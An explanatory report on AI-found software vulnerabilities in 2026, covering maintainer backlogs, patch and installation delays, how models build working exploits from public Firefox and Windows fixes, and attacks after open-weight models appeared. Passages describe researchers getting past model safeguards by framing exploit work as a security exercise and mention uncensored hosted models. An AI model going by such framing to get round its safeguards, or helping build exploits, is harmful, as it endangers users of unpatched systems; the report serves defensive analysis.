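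Unpaid people do much of this work. Several maintainers told Anthropic in the spring that they had far too little capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly to give them time to design patches. Gascón (2026) writes in *Newsletter #017* that unpaid volunteers do most of the security work for software written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many of those projects, published 34 CVEs in the first half of September, more than in any previous full month. It then paused its security operations from 17 September to 6 October to give the volunteers a rest, while still watching for emergencies, and there were none. curl had taken a similar break in the summer.

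Other projects have reduced the number of reports they accept. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* argues that backlogs have forced some bug bounty programmes, including curl's, to close.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits the company to agreeing on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports. This protects maintainers but leaves users no safer, because the backlog of flaws is then held at Anthropic instead of with the project. Under the rules for 2027, a maintainer who is making progress can get 14 more days. If a maintainer does not respond within 15 days, Anthropic plans to involve an outside coordinator and publish at the deadline.

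### Companies that search their own software

Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic. That is nearly three times the 97 patches that all the projects on Anthropic's dashboard had produced by 22 May, and more than ten times the number of flaws Mozilla had found with Opus 4.6 in Firefox 148. In September, the 202 fixes in the ledger came from 113 projects, an average of fewer than two per project.

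Firefox is open source too, so its public code does not explain the difference. Mozilla pays developers to work on Firefox. It also took part in the search, so it did not have to wait for another organisation's report or work out whether a stranger's report was genuine. It could also decide how many flaws to look for before each release.

Other companies show signs of similar progress, though few publish repair counts. In a May update, Anthropic reported that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Cloudflare, which runs part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity, but the update does not include how many it had fixed.

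Public records support the claim that large companies are repairing more. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counted about 1,300 high and critical CVEs from notable organisations in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos Preview. Software makers usually publish a CVE for their own product together with the patch, so much of the increase probably reflects fixed flaws. Other models or people may have found some of those flaws.

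In its first months, Glasswing mostly benefited software whose makers employed security staff. A small library that a few volunteers maintain may be just as important, because large companies build it into their products, but its flaws go unfixed for much longer.

### From patch to release

A patch protects users only once it is in a version they can install. Developers usually repair the main copy of their code first. Many users run older versions that still get security updates, and someone has to backport the patch, which means adapting it to each of those versions. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses Nisimi's search for flaws that developers had fixed in the main code but not in a released version. These gaps used to be very hard to find but are now easy to find.

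They also make Anthropic's count of 629 patches less certain. The dashboard describes these as fixes that maintainers have created and released, but its glossary only requires that a patch "has landed" after the report. A patch that has landed in the main code may not have reached users.

A release can take weeks even when the finder supplies the patch. AISLE supplied one for the OpenSSL flaw that Anthropic also found, but the developers still had to review it and put it into a release, which came 63 days after AISLE's report.

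Some software passes through several companies before it reaches a user. In wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, Mythos Preview found a flaw that would have let an attacker impersonate a bank's website. The library's developers have patched it, but the maker of a router or camera that contains wolfSSL has to add the new version to its own software, test it and release an update, which the owner then has to install. Nobody has published a typical duration for this whole process.

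### Installation

Measurements of installation time vary widely because they count from different events and cover different organisations. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) uses more than a billion records from Qualys, which sells tools for finding and patching flaws. The records cover flaws that CISA, the US cyber defence agency, lists as known to have been exploited, and time is counted from when CISA lists each flaw. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) describes a report by the credit rating agency Moody's that counts from the day a flaw becomes public and uses February 2026 data on flaws from the previous two years.

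The telecoms company Verizon publishes a yearly report on data breaches, with findings on both company systems and network devices. SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR Flags Major Patch Delays on VPNs, Edge Appliances* covers the 2025 edition, and the Center for Internet Security cites the 2026 edition.

| Systems | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Company systems in Qualys's records, 2025 | Exploited flaws still open 28 days after CISA listed them | 35% |
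| Typical organisation in Verizon's 2026 report | Time to fix a flaw completely | 43 days |
| Companies in Moody's report | Median time to patch exploited flaws | 87 days |
| Companies in Moody's report | Median time to patch flaws with no known exploitation | 107 days |
| Network devices in Verizon's 2025 report | Median time to patch fully, where owners did so | 32 days |

The 107-day figure fits Glasswing best, because Glasswing aims to get flaws fixed before anyone exploits them. Those 107 days are three quarters of the 143 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3, and they cover only installation. The data predate the surge in AI-found flaws, so the current figure could be higher or lower.

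Qualys's records show that in 2025 owners patched only 12.1% of affected copies before CISA listed the flaw as exploited, down from 16.6% a year earlier. The number they patched early rose by 30% to 63.7 million, but the share fell because the total number of copies that needed a patch rose by 78%.

The same thing happened after CISA listed a flaw. Companies took a median of nine days from detecting a flaw to fixing it, as they had the year before. But the share still open after 28 days rose from 27% to 35%, and about 9% showed no sign of being fixed. The Verizon report suggests that this may be close to the limit for any process in which people have to assess and approve each patch. Qualys benefits from that conclusion because it sells automated patching, but its figures do fit the conclusion. If companies were already at capacity in 2025, the extra patches from Glasswing could add to the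 backlog. In 2026, Microsoft broke its own record for the number of security updates in a monthly release three months in a row.

**Network devices** include firewalls and VPN gateways, which let staff connect to a company's network from outside. The 32-day median leaves out every device that the owners never fully patched, which makes network devices look better protected than company systems. The flaws measured were all zero-days that attackers had exploited, and owners had fully patched barely half of them. If the median included the unpatched half, it would be close to the longest repair time in the data. Tenable (2025) studied 17 flaws in such devices and found that repairs often lagged by months. The devices are attractive targets because they can be reached from the internet. They were involved in 22% of the breaches in Verizon's 2025 report that began with a known flaw, up from 3%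 the year before.

**Browsers and phones.** Firefox and Chrome download updates automatically and install them when the user restarts the browser, so most people don't have to decide whether to update. Mozilla's 271 fixes are unusually valuable because they were both written and installed quickly. Automatic updates still miss some devices, including the outdated iPhones that the Coruna exploits broke into.

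**Industrial and medical equipment.** A factory may be able to update a controller only when it stops production, and a hospital often needs the manufacturer's approval before it changes the software on a scanner. Some equipment stays in use after its maker stops updating it, such as the Windows XP machines that WannaCry infected in English hospitals. Glasswing finds flaws in this kind of software too, and Anthropic's public list includes a high-severity one in open62541, a library that industrial machines use to exchange data. Finding a flaw early in equipment that nobody will update helps only if the owner can protect the equipment another way, such as by disconnecting it from the internet.

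### AI-written patches and automatic updates

AI can also write patches, and the best evidence that this saves time comes from companies repairing their own code. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a scanning tool that Anthropic sells to businesses, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That is about 100 a day, compared with about three a day for the open-source flaws on the dashboard. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to businesses being able to change their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. The number of companies is unknown, and Anthropic did not say how serious the flaws were.

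For open-source projects, Anthropic attaches a suggested patch to its reports where it can. The maintainer still has to understand the flaw and check that the patch fixes it without breaking anything else. A poor patch can add work or create a new flaw. The Hacker News cites research by 1Password and Veracode on AI-written patches that introduced security risks. It also cites a finding that roughly 44% of AI coding tasks introduced such risks, but that figure covers all kinds of programming and is not an error rate for patches that a person has reviewed.

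Checking findings carefully before reporting them may help more than patching faster. Cornelißen's project uses AI to search for flaws in open-source software on a small scale, and checks each finding before reporting it. It reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, and the maintainers fixed 80% of them. Cornelißen has an interest in presenting the project well, and an average of eight reports per project is far easier to handle than curl's 45. But the share fixed is more than six times as high as for the flaws Anthropic has reported, which suggests that maintainers can fix most of what they receive if the reports are reliable and few.

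Money can buy some of that checking. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed $35 million in credits to open-source security work in August. But credits pay for the use of AI models, and the scarcest resource in most of these projects is the time of the few people who know the code well enough to approve a change.

Automatic updates shorten only the last step, installing the fix, which is one of the longest for many systems. They could have stopped most of the WannaCry infections in the English health service. Companies often turn them off for servers because a faulty update can stop the business, and they prefer to test each patch first. In May, Anthropic advised them to shorten that testing. Halving the 107-day median would still leave half of the affected systems open for more than seven weeks after the flaw became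 public.

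## How published fixes help attackers before users update

Attackers can use a security fix to find the flaw it repairs. Releasing fixes while a model is restricted therefore protects people who update quickly but can put people who update slowly at greater risk. This used to matter less, because experts often needed weeks to turn a fix into an exploit. In October 2026, Epoch AI showed that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could do this for Firefox within two days, for about $1,000.

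The patch gap is the time between a fix appearing in public code and reaching users. In an open-source project, it begins when developers change the public code, before users have an update to install. Microsoft keeps the Windows source code secret, so outsiders see a fix only when the update comes out. Users are then at risk until they install it, which can take days or months.

*Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how long attackers used to need. It cites a 2020 analysis by Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, in which 16 of 25 already patched flaws took a month or more to exploit. For Citrix Bleed, a well-known flaw from 2023, a public exploit appeared after about two weeks.

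### Exploits built from Firefox and Windows fixes

Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic gave six models 18 security fixes for the part of Firefox that runs the code in web pages. For each fix, the models received the public code change and Mozilla's severity rating, but not the confidential bug report. An exploit counted only if it worked on the old version and failed on the repaired one.

Claude Mythos Preview built eight working exploits in about 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. Claude Opus 4.8, a public model tested with its safeguards off, built two, and no other model built more than one. The median time between a fix becoming public and the release of the repaired browser was 19 days. For the flaw Mythos Preview exploited first, it was 18 days.

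The test left out some of an attacker's work. The researchers told the models which code changes were security fixes, whereas an attacker has to find them among all the other changes. They also tested one part of Firefox on its own, so the exploits did not have to get past the rest of the browser's protections.

The Windows test used 21 flaws that Microsoft had patched in January and February 2026. The models could compare the program before and after each patch and read Microsoft's short public notice, but they did not have the source code. Mythos Preview built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the computer, at an average cost of about $2,000. None of the other models built one. An attacker would first need some access to the machine, so these exploits would be one step in a longer attack.

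Secret source code therefore gives less protection than it once did. Microsoft had rated exploitation as unlikely or less likely for 14 of the 21 flaws, but Mythos Preview could use 13 of those 14 to crash the machine on demand. It also built a full exploit for one in Microsoft's lowest category. A company that uses these ratings to decide which patches can wait may be postponing the wrong ones.

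### Epoch AI's test with an open-weight model

In June, when Anthropic published these results, few people outside Project Glasswing could use Mythos Preview. From late August, people without access to it could use GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues found about as good at building browser exploits.

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive*, tried to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. They gave GLM-5.3 one version of Firefox at a time and only the information that was public when Mozilla released that version. After an initial instruction to look for fixes that had not yet reached users, the model worked without further help (Cornelißen, 2026, *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*). Mozilla publicly describes such fixes as ordinary improvements, so GLM-5.3 had to identify which ones concerned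 security.

GLM-5.3's task was to build a web page that would read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking anything. Such a page could steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites. GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions of Firefox that were current between 17 September and 26 October. It had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

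Mozilla was already releasing a new version about every 6.7 days (six in 40 days). An attacker who needed the full 48 hours would still have had more than four days, on average, before the next version.

The cost of about $1,000 per version does not include preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including early trials and building a realistic offline environment. Spread over six versions, that is about $17,000 each. But an attacker has to prepare only once, so a criminal group that attacked every new version would soon be paying little more than $1,000 for each.

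Every successful attack on the most recent versions needed a second, unpublished flaw as well as the public fixes. GLM-5.3 found that flaw in each attempt, so these results reflect both learning from fixes and finding new flaws. Epoch AI reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Ament and colleagues expect the repair to make similar attacks harder, but whether any would work against Firefox 159 is not known.

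A similar attempt on Google's Chrome failed after using about another $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues do not take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a more capable model might succeed. Five days after their article appeared, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which might be such a model.

Safeguards did not hinder the researchers. They presented the task as a security exercise but otherwise acted as an attacker would, and none of the companies that ran GLM-5.3 for them, including Z.ai, intervened. This fits Anthropic's tests, in which simple methods got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

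The experiment shows that the hardest technical step is now cheap. A real attacker would still have to get people to visit the web page and avoid detection, which an offline test cannot measure. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

### Time to exploit in real attacks

Records of real attacks also suggest that exploitation is getting faster, but the best-known figure is easy to misread. Mandiant put the average time from patch to first exploitation at 63 days for 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates it at −7 days for 2025, which means that exploitation began an average of seven days before the patch.

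VulnCheck instead counts from when a flaw's CVE is published. The table combines Mandiant's figures with those in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) and *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026).

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant: average time from patch to exploitation | −1 day | −7 days (estimate) | – |
| VulnCheck: share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of CVE publication | 23.6% | 29.0% | 23.4% |
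| VulnCheck: median time from CVE publication to known exploitation | – | 120 days | 80 days |

An average time from patch to exploitation can be negative because it includes zero-days, which attackers exploit before a patch exists. A flaw exploited 20 days before its patch counts as −20. Of the 138 exploited flaws from 2023 that Mandiant analysed, 97 (70%) were zero-days, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*.

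Mandiant's average doesn't measure how quickly attackers learn from fixes, because it also includes flaws exploited before the patch. Suppose that attackers exploit seven flaws 20 days before the patch and three flaws 30 days after it. The average is (7 × −20 + 3 × 30) / 10 = −5 days, although owners had a month to install three of the patches. If attackers learned to exploit those three within two days, the average would fall to −13.4 days. It would fall almost as far, to −12 days, if they got no faster with patches but exploited the other seven flaws for ten more days before the patch.

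In Mandiant's 2023 data, exploitation of already patched flaws was most likely to begin within a month of the patch, and nearly all of it began within six months.

VulnCheck's median fell by a third even though attackers had exploited a smaller share of the flaws by publication day. That suggests they are getting faster at exploiting flaws that are already public. The evidence is not conclusive, because the median also depends on how many old flaws attackers start using in a given period. The number of flaws exploited within 31 days also stayed roughly steady, at about 200, while the total number of CVEs grew. Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) that some flaws appear in a public advisory first and get a CVE only after attacks have begun, so the publication date does not always show when a flaw became public.

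VulnCheck's latest figures end two months before GLM-5.3's weights came out, so the model cannot explain any of these changes. Kutscher also does not regard AI as the direct cause of the breaches in 2025. Exploitation was already fast before attackers had an open-weight model with the capabilities Epoch AI tested.

### Who gains and who loses from a fix

A fix helps users who install it before attackers can build an exploit from it, or soon afterwards. The timeline below uses round numbers for illustration. Attackers need two days to build the exploit, and the software maker releases the update after a week. One of two users installs it the next day, and the other takes 100 days, close to the median of 107 that Moody's found for company systems.

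| Day | Event | Fast updater | Slow updater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The fix appears in public code | No exploit yet | No exploit yet |
| 2 | Attackers finish an exploit | Exposed | Exposed |
| 7 | The software maker releases the update | Exposed | Exposed |
| 8 | The fast updater installs it | Protected | Exposed |
| 107 | The slow updater installs it | Protected | Protected |

The fast updater is exposed for 6 days and the slow updater for 105. If defenders had not found the flaw, and attackers had discovered it themselves and used it for 30 days before an update came out, the fast updater would have been exposed for 31 days and the slow updater for 130. If the chance of attackers discovering it was 50%, the expected exposure without the early fix is half that, or 15.5 days for the fast updater and 65 for the slow one. The early fix cuts the fast updater's exposure by more than half but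 raises the slow updater's by about 60%.

The result depends on that 50%. The slow updater benefits from the fix only if attackers had more than an 81% chance of finding the flaw anyway (105/130), while for the fast updater 19% is enough (6/31). The chance that attackers find a flaw at some point in its life is higher than the yearly rediscovery rates from studies of human researchers. It rises further once attackers have a model as good as the defenders', which makes leaving a flaw unfixed worse for everyone.

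Counting days of exposure probably understates the risk to users who update slowly. A group that discovers a zero-day tends to keep it secret, but anyone can study a published fix.

A restricted release can reduce the harm by delaying the exploit that attackers would otherwise have on day 2. If they still needed 30 days to build it, the fast updater would never be exposed and the slow one would be exposed for 77 days instead of 105. This was closer to the situation in April 2026. But an owner who had not installed a June update by late August lost that protection when GLM-5.3's weights came out.

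### Faster releases, private fixes and automatic updates

Google has shortened Chrome's patch gap, the time between a public fix and the update that contains it. Fortnightly updates reduced it from 35 days to 15, according to BetaNews' *Google is switching to weekly Chrome updates to boost security*. Google moved to weekly security updates in 2023.

Firefox used to get a new version every four weeks with one scheduled update in between, so finished fixes could wait for weeks. In May 2026, *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151* (Meehan, 2026) announced a scheduled update every week, though Mozilla may skip one. Since September, Mozilla has also planned a full new version every two weeks, a change it calls an experiment (Sneddon, 2026, *Firefox is getting updates twice as fast from September*).

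If developers finish fixes at random times and put each one into the next update, a fix waits an average of half the interval between updates, or 84 hours on a weekly schedule. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes a trial of two security updates a week, which would reduce the average to 42 hours. GLM-5.3's fastest attempt took 12 hours. Attackers also have more fixes to choose from, since Google repaired 1,072 security flaws in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined.

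Developers could avoid this wait by keeping each fix private until it is ready to ship, as Ament and colleagues recommend. They also advise against publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could combine the flaws. Mozilla already does part of this by keeping the reports on repaired flaws closed until most users have updated, according to its *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026). But GLM-5.3 did not need the reports, because the code changes were public.

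Hiding the code changes too would protect users only until the update came out, because attackers could then compare the old and new versions, as Mythos Preview did with Windows. Private fixes also get less outside review and testing, so the updates are more likely to break something.

Fixes to shared components are harder to keep secret. Google counts about 1,700 components from other projects in the software that Chrome and its related projects ship to users. When a component's developers publish a fix, every product that contains the component has a patch gap, even if the product's own developers keep their fixes secret.

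Automatic updates shorten the time between a fix's release and its installation. Google needs one to two days to assess a flaw in Chrome and write, test and release a fix, so much of the remaining risk can come from waiting for users to restart the browser. On Macs, Chrome now restarts itself if an update is ready and no windows are open. Google is also developing a way to replace parts of the browser while it runs.

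Companies can force Chrome to restart after a deadline to apply updates. SC Media reported that Google keeps an edition with an eight-week release cycle for companies that test new versions first. Releasing features less often need not delay security fixes. Firefox's edition for organisations, for example, changes less often but still gets regular security updates.

None of this helps much with equipment that updates slowly. Epoch AI's researchers are especially worried about routers and phones, whose updates often take weeks or months to arrive, according to Cornelißen. Xiao and colleagues see preventing flaws as a more lasting remedy, for example by rewriting important components in languages that rule out common memory mistakes. Google is doing this for parts of Chrome, but the vast majority of the browser's code is still in C++, which lacks that protection.

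## What attackers did after comparable open-weight models appeared

In the three months after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August 2026, attackers caused less visible harm than some people had predicted in the spring. A series of critical flaws in October forced banks and websites offline, and one report describes a break-in at a network linked to the US government. But attackers are known to have used very few of the year's newly found flaws, and no confirmed evidence ties the main October events to an open-weight model. Three months is too short to tell whether the harm was small or has not yet been discovered.

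### What people predicted

Lambert collected three predictions from the days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview:

- Anthropic wrote on 7 April that such capabilities might spread to actors who would not use them safely, and that the consequences "could be severe".
- Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, predicted on 9 April that attackers with the model would have "a cornucopia of zero-day exploits" covering nearly all software. The result, Mowshowitz wrote, "would be chaos".
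- Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, said on 10 April that "it would be an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model.

Anthropic wrote only that the harm could be severe, so an autumn without severe harm doesn't refute its prediction. Wiblin's prediction is easier to test, but like the others it has no date and no threshold for damage. Wiblin and Mowshowitz were also discussing a model that attackers might get in April, when almost none of the flaws it had found had patches. By late August, defenders had been using that model for 143 days.

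Two later predictions were more specific. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expected attackers to begin automating much of their work with AI agents, probably before the end of 2026. In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (July 2026), Healey expected a return to the years when flaws in widely used software caused most incidents. In January 2003, for example, the investment bank where Healey worked disconnected from the internet for a week to install patches while a program called SQL Slammer was spreading.

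### PHP2Shell

PHP is a programming language that a large share of websites run on their servers. PHP2Shell is a pair of flaws in PHP itself that let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

Silcock (2026) reports in *Is this the new cyber normal?* that two security teams had each used closed AI models to find the flaws. Calif, a Californian company, used GPT-5.6 Sol in an OpenAI programme, and Google's Wiz used Gemini 4 Argon. A security audit had already found one of the flaws in 2024, but PHP's developers left it unfixed, partly because nobody could work out how to exploit it.

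News of the flaws leaked before the fix was ready. The PHP Group moved the release forward by a day, to 21 October, and announced it on the 20th, so website owners knew about the danger for a day before they could install the fix. The PHP Foundation blamed Calif for leaking a video of the exploit and another company, Chainguard, for publishing fixes six hours early.

Attackers were already trying to exploit the flaws by then. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October. The monitoring companies GreyNoise and CrowdSec first saw attempts on the morning of 21 October, a few hours before the fix. If the earlier date is right, somebody outside the two teams knew about the flaws before the PHP Group's announcement, either from an earlier leak or by finding them independently.

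Most of the attacks failed. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts by 22 October, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) reports attempts from 1,187 internet addresses in the first five days. The number of new addresses stayed at about 130 a day over the weekend. No public exploit worked reliably on a default PHP installation.

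GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) records more than 209,000 break-in attempts by 28 October. The first two successful break-ins came that day, a week after the fix. Both came from one address and hit GreyNoise's own decoy servers. These figures do not give a success rate, because some of the decoys may not have been running vulnerable software.

Also on 28 October, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that PHP2Shell attacks had hit targets in four countries and compromised 24 firewalls, leading to a breach at a network linked to the US government. It described the hackers as linked to China. Five days earlier, *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* (Kovacs, 2026) had found no confirmed break-in anywhere.

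The damage most people saw came from precautions. Japanese banks went offline, and Silcock lists Wikimedia, DeviantArt and British government sites among those affected. This is close to what Healey described, though at least some of the disruptions were shorter than the bank's week offline in 2003.

Defenders found these flaws using closed models, and people then leaked them. Attackers may have used AI to build their exploits, but nobody has shown that they did. Withholding GLM-5.3 would not have prevented the discovery or the leak.

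### GitLab and the other October events

In October, GitLab, which programming teams use to store and manage their code, patched two flaws with the maximum severity score of 10. Customers who had installed the 12 October update needed another one about ten days later, according to eSecurity Planet's *GitLab Patches Second 10.0 RCE Flaw in October, Forcing Another Security Update* (2026). The second flaw affected 12 years of releases.

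Someone used the other flaw against the GitLab server of Alpine Linux, a free operating system. Arghire (2026), in *Max-Severity GitLab Vulnerability Exploited Against Alpine Linux*, calls this exploitation, while The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) calls it an attempt. Alpine's team had upgraded GitLab, but the upgrade did not patch the flaw, which was in Ruby, the programming language GitLab depends on. The team rebuilt the server.

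Attackers were already quick to exploit GitLab flaws before GLM-5.3's weights were released. They began exploiting one soon after its disclosure in August, according to Arghire's *Critical GitLab Flaw Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* (2026), published eight days before the release. In September, they exploited another flaw one day after its disclosure, as Arghire reported in *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* (2026).

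Some commentators called the whole series of events "Black October". The table adds other events from three accounts. Help Net Security's *November 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) covers the Brotli flaw and Microsoft's response to eMudhra. Lambert mentions Binance. The remaining details are less reliable because they come from Le Fil IA's *[AINews] Octobre noir* (2026), an AI-written summary of a newsletter.

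| Event | Disclosure, attack or loss | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|
| PHP2Shell | Disclosure, attacks before the fix and a reported break-in | Closed models found the flaws |
| GitLab | Two disclosures and an attack on Alpine Linux | None established |
| Brotli, a compression format used on the web | Disclosure, with no known attacks by 6 November | None established |
| eMudhra, an Indian company that issued security certificates | Disclosure of weak keys, after which Microsoft stopped trusting its certificates | A researcher reports breaking the keys with Claude |
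| LiteLLM, software for connecting programs to AI models | Attack: one release contained a password stealer | None established |
| Zeabur, a hosting company | Reported loss: 321,810 compromised accounts | None established |
| ConnectWise, which makes software for managing computers | Reported break-in | Attackers used an AI-agent framework |
| Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange | Suspected theft of billions of dollars | None established |

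The ConnectWise case has the most direct reported link between AI and an attack. According to Le Fil IA, Microsoft attributed the break-in to Storm-0940, a group aligned with China. The group used ARTEX, an openly available framework for AI agents, against Microsoft 365 accounts at more than 2,250 organisations. It made about 2,900 login attempts a minute and in some cases gained privileged access within three hours. An open framework can direct a closed model, so the use of ARTEX does not show that the group used an open-weight model. Trying logins is also a different skill from finding and exploiting flaws.

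The suspected theft at Binance could be the largest loss in the table, but Lambert considers cryptocurrency a poor indicator of new harm because the industry has a long history of hacks.

### Counts of exploited flaws

Discovery accelerated in the autumn. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, counted 57,883 new CVEs in the first eight months of 2026, or about 240 a day. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the year's total had passed 70,000 by the end of September and reached 100,000 by 18 November. That is roughly 600 a day since the start of October.

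The number of flaws that attackers are known to use has grown much more slowly than the number of CVEs. Zero Day Clock counted 674 newly listed exploited flaws across several catalogues from January to August. *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl, 2026) reports that additions to CISA's list alone rose by 37% from the first nine months of 2025 to the same period of 2026, while the number of CVEs rose by 105%. Additions to CISA's list had risen by 30% the year before.

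Only the last of those nine months came after GLM-5.3's weights were released, so a sudden rise that month might not be visible in the 37% figure. Suppose additions are spread evenly over the year and had grown by 30% again from January to August. September would then have to be about 48% above that trend to raise the nine-month figure from 30% to 37%.

Microsoft's monthly releases are a more direct measure of the period after August. Before June, they averaged about 100 flaws. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) reports that September's release contained 975, three of which attackers had exploited. October's contained 1,415, and *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that attackers had exploited one. Both counts of exploited flaws date from soon after the releases, so they miss attacks that began later.

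Similarly, VulnCheck knew of attacks on about 0.5% of the flaws Anthropic's models had discovered, or two of the 442 CVEs that credit Anthropic.

CISA's list counts flaws rather than attacks, so a flaw that criminals use against one company counts as much as one they use against ten thousand. CISA also needs evidence of exploitation before it adds a flaw, so the list can miss flaws that attackers are already using. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) gives an example. OpenEMR is free medical records software used by an estimated 100,000 providers. VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in it on 8 November and set up vulnerable decoy servers in seven countries. Attackers arrived the next day, and over 23 days they made more than 1,000 attacks using eight flaws. None of the eight was on CISA's list by 4 December.

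Counting published exploit code would be a worse measure. VulnCheck's researchers reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups in 2026 by mid-August, close to the total for all of 2025. But *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that the most common reason for rejecting an entry was that it contained no exploit code, and many were AI-written placeholders.

The security company Rapid7 found signs of AI use in 8% of the incidents it tracked from July to September, according to Townsend (2026), in *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*. Nearly two thirds of that quarter had passed before GLM-5.3's weights were released. The 8% is also probably too low, because a victim's computers rarely show what software the attacker used to prepare.

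### Lambert's argument and his revision

On 6 October Lambert argued that the April warnings had been wrong. If Mythos Preview had leaked as an open-weight model in April, he wrote, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level, and more than a month later there was little public sign that anything had changed.

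In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) summarised Lambert's article, in which Lambert acknowledged that he still had much to learn about cybersecurity and that a real answer would take years. Lambert also pointed out that most publicly documented attacks using AI had involved closed models. Blanco replied that an attack can happen without anyone tracing it to a particular model.

PHP2Shell came two weeks later. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026), a podcast of 25 October, Lambert and his co-host Florian Brand asked whether they had been wrong. They listed reactions ranging from a post they summarised as saying that PHP "hasn't caused a disaster yet" to Azeem Azhar's essay "The internet's Wuhan moment".

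On 30 October Lambert partly revised his view. When some critics told him that nobody in AI safety had predicted a true disaster, he answered with the quotations from April. He largely stood by his argument but said he was nervous about it. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for what he now called an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software. He also gave more credit to people who had predicted instability without exaggerating it. He wrote that the chaos had so far been confined to those running large digital products.

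Lambert uses what happened in September to judge what would have happened in April, but in April Mozilla and other large companies had not yet repaired the flaws Mythos Preview found. This difference matters less for open-source software. By November, maintainers had patched only about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, so attackers with GLM-5.3 still had many old flaws to find. If a large supply of unpatched flaws were enough to cause a disaster, there should have been clearer signs of one by December. Their absence is evidence against Wiblin's prediction, though not decisive, and doesn't contradict Anthropic's more cautious one.

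### Why there was not more visible harm

The best-supported explanation is that an attack requires more than a flaw, and the least supported is that early repairs prevented most of the damage. Attackers' delays in adopting AI and victims' delays in discovering break-ins probably also contributed, but it is hard to say how much at this early stage.

**Attacks need more than a flaw.** PHP2Shell was public, severe and present on a huge number of servers, yet attackers took a week to get a confirmed success. Lambert makes the same point about Epoch AI's Firefox exploit, which works only if the victim visits the attacker's web page. After breaking in, an attacker also has to move through the network without being caught and find something worth stealing. If these later steps are the main obstacle, models that are only better at finding flaws will not add much harm. Models that can carry out whole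 attacks might add more, but Kimi K3.1 Pro, which equalled Mythos 5 at simulated network attacks, had been available for only a month by early December. Seized servers or leaked messages could provide direct evidence that the later steps are the obstacle if they showed that criminals had working exploits they never managed to use.

**Attackers may be slow to change their methods.** Saxe argues that logging had discouraged attackers from using closed models, since the developer could later see their targets and tactics. Open-weight models remove that risk, but running GLM-5.2 privately took eight expensive chips. Hardware is becoming less of an obstacle because companies now sell online access to open-weight models that don't refuse requests, according to links in Lambert and Brand's podcast. Criminals may also have little need for new flaws. Rosendahl found that about a third of the flaws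 CISA added to its list in the first nine months of 2026 dated from 2025 or earlier, and other researchers at Cisco note that attackers reuse the same few flaws against many organisations. If slow adoption is the explanation, investigators should find privately run models in a growing share of incidents during 2027, even if models stop improving.

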